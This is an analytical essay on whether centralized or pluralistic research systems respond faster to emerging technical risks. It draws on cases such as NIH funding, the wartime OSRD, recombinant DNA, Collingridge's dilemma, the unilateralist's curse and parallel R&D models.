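# Do Centralized or Pluralistic Research Systems Respond Faster to Emerging Technical Risks?

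## What is compared, and how the speed of a response is measured

A research system is the set of bodies that decide which research goes ahead, who pays for it and who may publish the results. In a centralized system, a single authority can make these decisions and stop work already under way. In a pluralistic system, many funders, laboratories and firms decide separately, so no single refusal ends a line of work. When a new technology or disease turns out to be dangerous, someone has to notice the danger, hazardous work may have to stop, and money and researchers have to move into reducing the danger. Whether a centralized or a pluralistic system completes these steps sooner remains in dispute.

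Much of the historical argument relies on five episodes. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2003, bears on who finds a hazard first and who is free to report it. Recombinant DNA, which biologists learned to make in the early 1970s by splicing together genetic material from different organisms, raised the question of whether independent laboratories can restrain themselves. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more transmissible or more harmful, tests how fast a government funder can stop work it pays for. The damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, tests whether competing firms switch to safer products without outside pressure. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, a central authority and the researchers outside it had different ideas of safety.

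### How many bodies decide, and what steers them

Arguments about central direction in research borrow much of their vocabulary from an older argument about economic planning, and this has caused confusion. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, defined central planning as the direction of a whole economy by one authority under one plan, and competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons". These definitions equate a market with a large number of decision-makers. In research, how many bodies can decide is a separate question from whether government orders or expected profit mainly steer them. The terms "state-directed" and "market-driven" describe only the steering. For example, a government can fund hundreds of independent panels, and a market can have a single seller. Hayek did allow for the single seller, describing monopoly as a "halfway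 house" between central planning and competition that many people talk about but few like when they see it.

The two questions can have very different answers, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shows. It is the largest single funder of medical research in the world, and its entire budget, over $47 billion in fiscal year 2024, is government money. But it has 27 institutes and centers, and Congress gives 24 of them their own appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2025). Outside scientists review the competitive grants and contracts that fund more than 80 percent of the research it supports, and the money reaches over 2,500 institutions. In *Overview of NIH Budget* (2024), the agency's budget director, Neil Shapiro, calls it "Legally Decentralized but Functionally Integrated". The NIH therefore chooses what to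 start much like a pluralistic system, but it looks more centralized when stopping work, because one set of rules can bind every grantee, though not privately funded researchers.

A system can also become more centralized or more pluralistic. In September 2026 the White House was planning an executive order under which a committee would sign off on NIH grants and could perhaps veto them. The committee's reported members included the president's budget director, according to Mogensen's *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH* (2026). Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) reported that the White House dropped the plan within days, after senators who control the agency's budget objected. The plan could still return in a new form, according to *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott,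 2026). In a spending law that runs to mid-December, Congress also delayed a related rule that would have political appointees review discretionary grants and let agencies end more of them "for convenience". The order would have changed how many bodies could block a grant outright, though the money would still have come from the same government.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, operates in a market economy, but for decades it had nearly sole control of its subject. Until the 1970s the most advanced techniques were secret and only a small commercial market existed, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1980 the NSA offered to replace the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, as the funder of all unclassified work on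 codes. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding it. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the foundation's acting director confirmed this in a letter to two journals that November and added that the foundation would coordinate its support with the NSA. Both funders were part of the government, but a researcher turned down by one could still apply to the other.

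The Soviet Union is often cited as an example of research under one authority, but its research was only partly directed from above. *Soviet Energy Technologies*, a study of Soviet energy research up to the 1970s, describes a mixture of central direction and initiative from below. Central bodies listed the major problems for each five-year plan and drew up special coordination plans for those that involved several ministries. In the plan for 1966–1970, these coordination plans accounted for only 40 percent of research and development spending. Most of the remainder began lower down, often in institutes run by the ministries, and no central body was mainly responsible for energy research as a whole. Weapons research was also divided among many institutions. A 1982 report by the think tank RAND lists nine military-production ministries and two coordinating agencies. Each ministry had sole authority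 over its own institutes but was one of many petitioning the central planners, who presumably had the last word.

Expected profit guides research in a chemical firm, but a single management can start or stop a laboratory's program in an afternoon. Whether the industry is pluralistic depends on how many rivals can take up work the firm drops. Where one producer dominates the market, its refusal to pursue a line of work may nearly end it, and the industry is best described as Hayek's halfway house between central planning and competition. The labels "centralized" and "pluralistic" therefore fit a particular kind of work at a particular date much better than they fit a whole country.

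### Four stages and their lags

Responding to a risk can involve recognition, restraint, redirection and persistence. These can happen years apart, so it helps to date each one separately. A lag is the time between recognition and a stated later step.

Recognition is the point at which someone has described a risk openly enough for others to act on it. A classified file or a firm's internal memorandum does not count, however accurate, because nobody outside can use it. Since the lags start at recognition, the wait before it needs a separate measure, which runs from the first sign that someone observed, such as a patient with an unexplained illness or an odd laboratory result. Historians can usually date that first sign only in retrospect, and they sometimes disagree about it.

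Restraint means stopping or limiting hazardous work, whether by a voluntary pause, a funding ban or a law. It usually takes the form of a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed temporary stop to a kind of research. The restraint lag is the time from recognition of the risk to the first such step. This measure makes a system look faster than it is when a few careful laboratories stop early and the rest carry on, so the date on which a restraint covers nearly everyone should be recorded separately.

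Redirection is the movement of money and researchers into work that makes a hazard smaller or better understood. Much of this work is safety research, which aims to measure, prevent or contain a hazard and includes the search for safer substitutes. The redirection lag ends when the movement becomes measurable, for instance when safety research has doubled its share of a field's grants. An announcement of new priorities is not enough, because most grants in any year continue earlier awards. Shapiro reports that the NIH has about three continuing grants for every one that it awards in open competition in a given year. Suppose that all grants are the same size and run for four years, which gives that ratio, and that the agency sends a fifth of each year's new awards to safety research on a new hazard. That research would hold 5 percent of all grants after one year (a fifth of a quarter), 10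 percent after two, and the full 20 percent only after four. A faster shift requires extra money, such as the supplements that the NIH can add to existing grants, or breaking existing commitments, which a power to end grants for convenience would make easier.

Persistence is how long a restraint or redirection lasts, measured from when it begins to when it lapses. Longer persistence is usually better, but if a hazard proves smaller than people feared, lifting the restraint is the correct response.

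Which system is faster can depend on the stage of the response. In this invented example, a country with a centralized research system and one with a pluralistic system face the same dangerous solvent. The figures are in months after the first sign of harm.

| Step | Centralized | Pluralistic |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 24 | 3 |
| First restraint | 26 | 21 |
| Measurable redirection | 30 | 33 |
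| Safety research falls back to its old share | 54 | 93 |

The centralized country restrains the work two months after recognizing the problem, while its neighbor takes eighteen. But the centralized country takes two years to admit that there is a problem, so its people breathe the solvent for five months longer. It redirects research 6 months after recognition, compared with 30 for its neighbor, and three months earlier by calendar date. Its safety research then lasts two years, and its neighbor's lasts five. Which country is faster depends on the measure, so choosing a single number for "speed of response" decides the result. The roles could as easily have been reversed, with a secretive industry in the pluralistic country and an alert health ministry in the centralized one.

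### Collingridge's dilemma

Any research system would find it hard to recognize a technology's harms while the technology is still easy to control. The standard account of this problem, David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, argues that a young technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The best-known version of the argument, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", appears in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

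Early knowledge of a technology is poor because many of its effects appear only once people use it at scale and adjust their habits to it. Control becomes harder later because factories go up, workers and customers come to depend on the product, and a group forms with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken, and he considered a technology forgiving if people could discover and repair a mistake quickly and at little loss.

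A slow recognition stage does more damage than its length suggests, because the technology becomes more entrenched in the meantime, which lengthens the restraint lag. The two-month restraint lag in the invented centralized country therefore seems somewhat optimistic, since two years of undisturbed sales would leave more plants to close and more people to object.

Collingridge's remedy was to make small, reversible decisions and keep several technical options open, which partly supports pluralism. He distrusted large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. But he did not think competition solved the problem, because rival firms or states may all race to improve the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. A market economy also does not protect a field from depending on too few experts. In the 1930s, the findings of one leading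 authority on lead became the basis for an incorrect limit on safe exposure.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how to give them influence over stronger interests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson accepts that the tension between knowledge and control in Collingridge's dilemma is real. But he argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the extreme version, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control. Institutions can therefore shorten delays, and it makes sense to ask which ones do.

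### What a few famous cases can and cannot show

Well-documented cases can show that something is possible. One instance of independent laboratories voluntarily stopping dangerous work refutes the claim that only a central authority can stop it, and one instance of a central authority stopping such work would refute the opposite claim. Cases also let a historian trace how much time was spent finding the hazard, arguing about it or waiting for a budget. But they cannot establish how often any of this happens.

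Part of the trouble is that these five cases are well known because the hazard was large or the dispute was public. A danger that a firm or ministry quietly removed leaves little trace, and one that nobody recognized leaves none. Secrecy makes the distortion worse, because a closed system can hide its failures and may not publicize its successes. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) examined what had and had not worked in ten deliberately diverse cases from different countries and sectors, and concluded that no single approach to oversight suits every technology. Even ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but researchers who study a varied set are less likely to mistake the features of famous controversies for features of risk in general.

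Two systems also rarely face the same risk at the same time. American agencies, firms or scientists are central to four of the five episodes, so most of the available comparisons are between American arrangements that dealt with different hazards in different decades. If biologists in the 1970s responded faster than virologists did forty years later, the cause might be the structure of funding, but it might equally be the size of the field or the fact that the later group already had an example to follow or avoid.

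Wealth and scientific strength also complicate the comparison. A country with thousands of well-equipped laboratories will probably find hazards sooner however it organizes them, and a funder with a growing budget can support new work without cutting other projects. Congress raised the NIH budget from $13.7 billion to $27.1 billion between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, the year of SARS, and then gave the agency low growth or cuts until 2015. The budget alone could therefore explain a burst of American coronavirus research after 2003 followed by a decline, even if the number of people deciding what to fund had no effect.

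A good outcome can also be the result of luck. After the pause in recombinant DNA research, scientists went back to work under tighter laboratory rules and no catastrophe followed. Parson observes that this outcome fits a dangerous gamble that happened to succeed just as well as it fits a sound assessment of the risk. Dates and lags only record when people acted, so they can't show whether people were right to act as they did.

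## The case for central direction

People who want one authority to direct the response to a dangerous technology argue that laboratories and firms leave safety research to one another, that scattered funders cannot move scientists and money quickly, and that no voluntary pause binds everyone. Their case is mostly about restraining dangerous work and redirecting research. It is weaker on recognizing risks, and critics focus on that.

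The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal made the classic argument for planned research in his 1939 book *The Social Function of Science*. Bernal, a Marxist who admired Soviet research, thought that British science was underfunded, badly coordinated and steered by profit and preparation for war. He argued that firms kept their results secret and that work with wide public benefit but no prospect of profit lacked money. He wanted a plan for science as a whole, with far more public funding. He accepted that discoveries can't be scheduled, so he wanted the plan to be flexible and working scientists to help write and revise it.

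### Who pays for safety research

Published evidence that a solvent damages the liver is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. Suppose ten firms sell the solvent, and a study would cost $10 million and save each firm $3 million in lawsuits and wasted investment. Together the firms would save $30 million, but a firm that paid alone would lose $7 million, so each waits for another to pay. An authority can charge each firm $1 million and commission the study, and it can also commission a study that every firm would prefer not to see.

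In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argues that research into a technology's risks seldom offers the returns that private investors look for, and so generally depends on public money. His main example is the car. For decades people learned about the dangers of cars from accidents, and regulators relied on reports that often omitted the cause. Insurers eventually realized that safer cars would mean fewer claims, and they paid for crash tests. The example only partly supports Frazier, because a private group did pay for research once it had a stake in the results, although only after the danger had become obvious.

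Frazier wants governments to pool money in an international body because he thinks individual countries lack the funds, expertise and independence. But he does not want all the research done in one place. He considers a single laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center, less workable than a panel that meets periodically to assess research done elsewhere, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

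A government can pay for research without directing it. Vannevar Bush, who ran American civilian research during the Second World War, argued in 1945 that industry would fund applied research but too little basic research. Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock* that Bush concluded the government should pay and scientists should choose the work. The public-good argument therefore justifies taxes and grants, but a defender of central direction needs another reason to centralize the choice of research.

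### Moving scientists and money at once

One reason to favor central direction is speed, since an authority that can reassign money and researchers does not have to wait for old grants to expire or for researchers to propose something new.

Chinese officials call this kind of mobilization the "whole-nation system". The phrase was long associated with state-run training for elite sport, and officials cite the atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite programs of the 1960s and 1970s as models for research. In October 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a "new-type" whole-nation system to make breakthroughs in core technologies under a socialist market economy. In September 2022 a central reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping adopted guidelines for the system that give roles to the market and society as well as to government. The state picks targets and concentrates resources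 on them, while firms do much of the work. Defenders can also cite China's mobilization of laboratories against SARS in 2003, but the system's stated purpose is technological strength and security, and making technologies safer is at most a secondary aim.

The best historical evidence comes from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how it worked. Bush took a proposal to President Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, and Roosevelt created the office's forerunner fifteen days later. Within about a year it had placed more than 200 contracts. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists had taken part in the research. The budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million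 two years later.

Ideas for weapons research came from the office's own specialist sections, the armed services or Allied governments. A section drafted a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. A committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent requests on the spot. The medical branch invited proposals from laboratories and sent them to more than thirty committees of outside experts, whose grades it usually followed. When nobody knew which approach would work, the office paid for several. In May 1942 it was backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, which its official historian described as "five horses running neck and neck".

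The office surveyed the country's laboratories and favored those that could start with the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. It could review a project within a week, and contractors usually began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before a contract was signed. Contracts were short, often about six months, which tied up less of the budget in old commitments, and there was an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension. They stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers.

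The office tried to shorten the path from laboratory to use by finding manufacturers for trial production and sending scientists to the front to make sure soldiers used new devices properly. Penicillin shows how much coordination could achieve, though much of the achievement belonged to others. American firms raised output from 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The office's medical branch persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them, negotiated waivers from antitrust scrutiny and organized the clinical trials. But the firms paid for their own work on production methods, and a different agency, the War Production Board, led the expansion of factories. The office was also funding research on synthetic penicillin, and the possibility that it would succeed allegedly made firms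 slower to invest in plants for the natural kind.

According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), the medical program awarded 590 contracts and cost around $400 million in 2024 dollars. Partly because of the program, the ratio of American military deaths from disease to deaths from combat injuries fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. This comparison overstates the program's effect because the 1918 influenza pandemic raised the earlier figure. The malaria research also produced less for the war than its scale suggests. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but troops ended up taking atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. The program's contribution was to show that atabrine was safe and effective enough to order soldiers to take it.

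The change of direction outlasted the emergency. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, compared subjects that the medical program had supported with subjects it had not. In supported subjects with little research before the war, publications were up nearly 100 percent in the early 1950s and about 60 percent in 1970. In well-established supported subjects, most of the gain had faded by 1970. A few years of directed money seem to have had the most lasting effect where they opened a field, because researchers kept using the new tools and techniques after the office closed.

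### How central the wartime office was

Gross and Sampat describe the office as "centralized in direction but decentralized in performance". It hired laboratories that it did not own. Ten universities received about 61 percent of its research money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23 percent. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, but after several firms refused to sign, the office gave contractors the first right to file. The Naval Research Laboratory treated it as a competitor. The office could start, extend or end the projects it paid for, but it had no general power to stop a firm from pursuing its own research. Its record is therefore good evidence that one body with a large budget can redirect research quickly, but it is poor evidence about whether such a body can restrain research.

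It also had advantages that few authorities have in peacetime, including an almost unlimited budget, the president's trust and scientists with friends and relatives in combat. It relied on basic science done before the war and put little into new basic research. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's first postwar grants program, wrote in 1946 that during the war "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed", though such bypaths often led to more important findings than the main road.

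Gross and Sampat think the American response to COVID-19 might have benefited from a single body managing a broad range of research. They report that the NIH could not turn quickly to the new disease, partly because it depends on reviewing proposals that investigators initiate. But they also call new funders, including a philanthropic program of fast grants, extremely useful. When a private donor moves before the government, that is an argument for having many funders. Their earlier paper, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), treats the choices between top-down and bottom-up priorities, and between concentrated and distributed funding, as trade-offs.

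### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint gives the advocate of central direction a stronger argument, because one laboratory that carries on can undo the caution of all the others. Suppose that *n* laboratories could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good, and that each wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability *p*. A given laboratory holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

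1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead with a harmful experiment, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent for 5 laboratories and 88 percent for 20. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every agent wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of the experiment as to overestimate it, but the experiment goes ahead if the most optimistic agent favors it.

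The size of the curse depends on *p*, which falls as the harm becomes more obvious. At *p* = 0.01, twenty independent laboratories have an 18 percent chance of at least one mistake. Laboratories whose researchers read the same journals and trained under the same professors will share some of their errors, so each additional laboratory adds less risk. If they always erred together, the chance would stay at *p* however many there were.

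Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks agents in this position to become less likely to act alone. They say agents can do this by pooling their data and reasoning. If agents cannot communicate, each can demand a higher estimated benefit before going ahead, because an agent that acts alone is probably the most optimistic. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but deferring to an existing law, a majority vote or even a guess at how the others would vote. None of these remedies requires a central command. One of their examples is the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, which American biologists agreed among themselves to observe until they could discuss the risks together.

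Suppose each of five laboratories independently has a 10 percent chance of making the mistake. If they act separately, the chance that at least one makes it is 41 percent. A single authority with the same judgment as one laboratory would make it 10 percent of the time. If the five vote and abide by the majority, at least three must err at once, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for making one decision with many independent judges, and an authority that consults nobody gets only some of the benefit.

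The same formula applies to vetoes. If a useful safety project needs the consent of five offices, and each wrongly refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent. A central system with many internal vetoes can therefore be worse at starting good work than a pluralistic one. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this trade-off between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting projects.

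A vote cannot compel a laboratory that ignores it. National law can, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may only move the unilateralist's curse from laboratories to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the experiment is the most likely to allow it.

### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an extreme version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing even the most condemned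 acts, no institution reliably solves the gravest disputes between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

To show why scattered control fails, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. If he explains why, he spreads the secret, and if he doesn't, few will listen. Even if the government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, excluded students work out the reason, employees leak the secret, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who would use such technologies for mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because for many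 of these technologies a very small number of attackers would be enough.

He concludes that a general defense would need extremely effective preventive policing, based on constant surveillance, and strong global governance. Both would have to exist in advance, since they take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He estimates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

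Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on whether to create such powers. It applies most strongly to weapons that need no rare materials, costly equipment or specialist training. Where a hazard does need them, an authority can control a few points of supply. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service rather than selling the machines to anybody. The argument also gives only limited support to central direction within one country, because he thinks better domestic surveillance could just as easily make matters worse if states themselves have reasons to use a dangerous technology.

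### An authority that is wrong or silent

The obvious objection is that a central authority may make a mistake and impose it on everyone, or hide a danger it is responsible for. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way.

Defenders of central direction reply that a central authority can be designed to hear dissent. Bernal wanted scientists to help write the plan, and the wartime office showed how scientists could advise a central authority. When its leaders disagreed about whether atomic fission was worth the money, they appointed a committee of physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research. The committee recommended a "strongly intensified effort" and warned that useful results would probably take years. Outside experts graded medical proposals, and the office funded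 rival methods so that a program could survive one wrong guess.

These arrangements worked well for technical questions within a goal the government had already chosen, but did much less for people who questioned the goal. Szilard unsuccessfully urged the government to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area before using it on a city. After the war many of the project's scientists favored international control of atomic energy, but by then, as Bostrom notes, others were making nuclear policy.

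Concealment is harder to prevent by design. The wartime office restricted what its divisions could tell one another for security, and a committee's frank but secret report does not amount to recognition. Someone may have to break ranks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of the people with access would presumably have voted against the leak, so a strict principle of conformity would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record does not clearly show that conformity would have done more good than harm. They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, by an online critic, takes up their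 admission about the historical record.

Including outsiders would probably answer the objection, but they can judge a danger only if someone is allowed to tell them about it. An authority designed to prevent concealment would therefore have to let people it does not control publish their findings, giving up one of the powers that make a research system centralized.

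## The case for many independent decision-makers

Freedom to publish is of little use to researchers who suspect a danger but cannot afford to investigate it. Defenders of pluralistic research systems therefore want many funders, so that a researcher whom one turns away can try another. Suppose that each funder has a 20 percent chance of paying to investigate a sound but unwelcome warning. If ten funders judge independently, the chance that at least one will pay is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, except that there the one party that goes ahead does harm. Having many funders also makes it more likely that a baseless warning will be investigated. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of believing such a warning, the chance that at least one of the ten will believe it is 40 percent, though the usual result is only an unnecessary study.

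Pluralists also argue that nobody knows in advance which research will reveal a hazard. Pedraza-Fariña, in *Innovation and the Limits of Predictive Governance* (2025), gives the example of global warming, which scientists came to see as a serious problem in the late 1960s by combining results from fields that were not studying it. Nuclear weapons research supplied data on how gases absorb infrared radiation. Archaeologists' radiocarbon dating provided a way to identify carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Concern about nuclear waste led to the discovery that the ocean could absorb less carbon dioxide than scientists had predicted. Governments ran the weapons programs, so the example supports having many lines of research more than having many funders.

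### Coordination without a director

The chemist Michael Polanyi opposed the British movement for planned science to which Bernal belonged. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a team doing a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can watch one stretch of the puzzle and add a piece as soon as someone else's makes that possible. Polanyi thought that a single authority would "paralyse their cooperation", because the team could then do no better than the one person directing it.

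Scientists read one another's latest published results, pick problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and publish answers that change which problems are worth attempting next. Each scientist understands only a fraction of science but can judge work in neighboring fields. These overlapping judgments produce common standards from astronomy to medicine. Funders can use these standards to decide which fields deserve more money.

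Polanyi's evidence that planning fails was weak. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and saw it have almost no effect. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. But the committees that compiled the lists had no power over the universities they advised. The American wartime office, which had plenty of money, did redirect researchers. Polanyi accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

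Michael Polanyi thought authority was much better at ending research than at guiding it: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example was the Soviet Union, which stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. A government with that power could use it to stop dangerous research, but it could also close a field in which scientists are discovering a hazard. No single authority can do that when many people decide independently what to study.

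Polanyi's argument supports having many funders less than it first seems to. He wrote that it does not matter whether money comes from a few sources or many, as long as scientific opinion guides how it is spent. A single agency that followed the advice of outside scientists would meet that condition. He also judged scientific merit by plausibility, scientific value and originality, not by relevance to public danger. A study confirming that a common solvent damages the liver might score poorly on originality even if it saved many lives. Mutual adjustment probably draws researchers to scientifically interesting hazards faster than to dull ones.

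### Overlapping authorities

According to *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012), the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom applied Polanyi's idea to the study of government. In the 1960s, reformers complained that American metropolitan areas had too many governments, whose overlapping jurisdictions and duplicate services wasted money. The Ostroms replied that some services are cheaper on a large scale and others on a small one, and that competition requires several suppliers in the same area. They called a system polycentric if it had many formally independent centers of decision. Aligica and Tarko add that these centers operate under a common set of rules.

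The Ostroms' team tested this on police departments. They compared neighborhoods served by small independent departments with similar nearby neighborhoods served by the Indianapolis city force, then repeated the work in other areas and surveyed residents of 109 cities. Places with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with only one or two large ones.

Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, extended the argument to a global hazard. She saw the main advantage of a polycentric approach as letting authorities at several levels try different measures and compare the results. She also doubted that a single worldwide policy would win enough trust from citizens and firms to work.

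In research, this means that a health ministry, a university safety committee and a charity may all have some say over the same hazard, and one may notice what another has missed. In *Polycentric structure and informal norms*, Tarko argues that political pressure and self-interested funders will probably distort research only slightly as long as science keeps its many centers and informal norms. The police studies only weakly support such claims, because a neighborhood gets most of the benefit of its own police, while anyone can use the results of a safety study.

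### Rival approaches at the same time

The argument for speed is that independent decision-makers can try several approaches at once when no one knows which will work. If each of four independent methods of making a hazard safer has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent.

Running approaches side by side can also save time. Suppose that four teams will each succeed after 24 months on average, and that their times follow an exponential distribution, so a team still at work has the same chance of finishing in any given month, however long it has already worked. Four teams together are about four times as likely to produce a result in that month, so the first result arrives after 6 months on average. The gain comes entirely from the unpredictability of the times. If every team took exactly 24 months, the first result would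 also take 24 months.

The economist Richard Nelson worked out when this is worth the money while studying US Air Force research at RAND. In a 1961 article he imagined an air force that wants a new fighter and can choose among several designs. Building and testing each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a poor design only if it finds no good one. The last column below adds $1 million for every month until completion.

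| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent and so saves more than it costs. If a month's delay costs $1 million, a third prototype is worth its slight extra cost, but a fourth is not.

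Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months, which is about $10 million less and 19 months longer than building three at once. Parallel work is therefore better only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000, as it often will when people are being hurt in the meantime. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel work most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

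### Approaches that share an assumption

The 76 percent figure depends on the four approaches being independent. Suppose four teams are trying to make the solvent safe, and all of them assume an impurity is causing the liver damage. That assumption has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each team's method of removing the impurity has a 60 percent chance of working. If it is wrong, none of the methods works. Each team alone still has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4<sup>4</sup>), or 49 percent, and adding more teams can never raise it above 50 percent. Two teams with independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance, would do slightly better, at 51 percent.

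Rival teams often do share assumptions. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that much scientific knowledge is public, as are many of the possible approaches to a problem. Scientific opinion also makes people cautious about the same ideas. Polanyi describes experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing implausibly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault with the experiments, but nobody believed the results or thought them worth repeating. Polanyi thought the physicists had probably missed nothing, and he accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work in the course of keeping out cranks. All ten funders might react the same way to a true warning that sounded equally implausible, and the chance of finding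 a willing one would then fall from 89 percent back toward 20.

### Why competing firms may choose the same research

Many firms in a market can all choose the same line of research because the same profits attract them. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* explains how this leads to too little work on alternatives that will matter only later. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrates the problem with the electric car. A firm that improves the electric car before many people want one earns little at first, and by the time the market grows, a competitor will probably have produced something better. But the competitor may have built on the earlier improvement, so society still benefits from the first firm's work even though that firm earned little from it.

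Kortum's simplified version of the model shows how large the gap can be. In one example, improvements to the current product would arrive every four years if all researchers worked on it, and improving the alternative is twice as easy. The alternative replaces the current product after ten years on average, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Firms then put only a tenth of their research into the alternative, while a planner who counted the benefits to society would put all of it there.

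A safer substitute for a product that is still legal and popular is in much the same position as the early electric car. Its market may appear only when customers become frightened or a government acts, and a firm that starts early may not be the one that profits. This is a reason not to rely on expected profit to steer research, but Acemoglu also argues that diversity among researchers partly corrects the problem, because people with different interests, skills and beliefs will work on alternatives that a profit-maximizing firm would neglect. Adding more firms with the same incentives does not have this effect.

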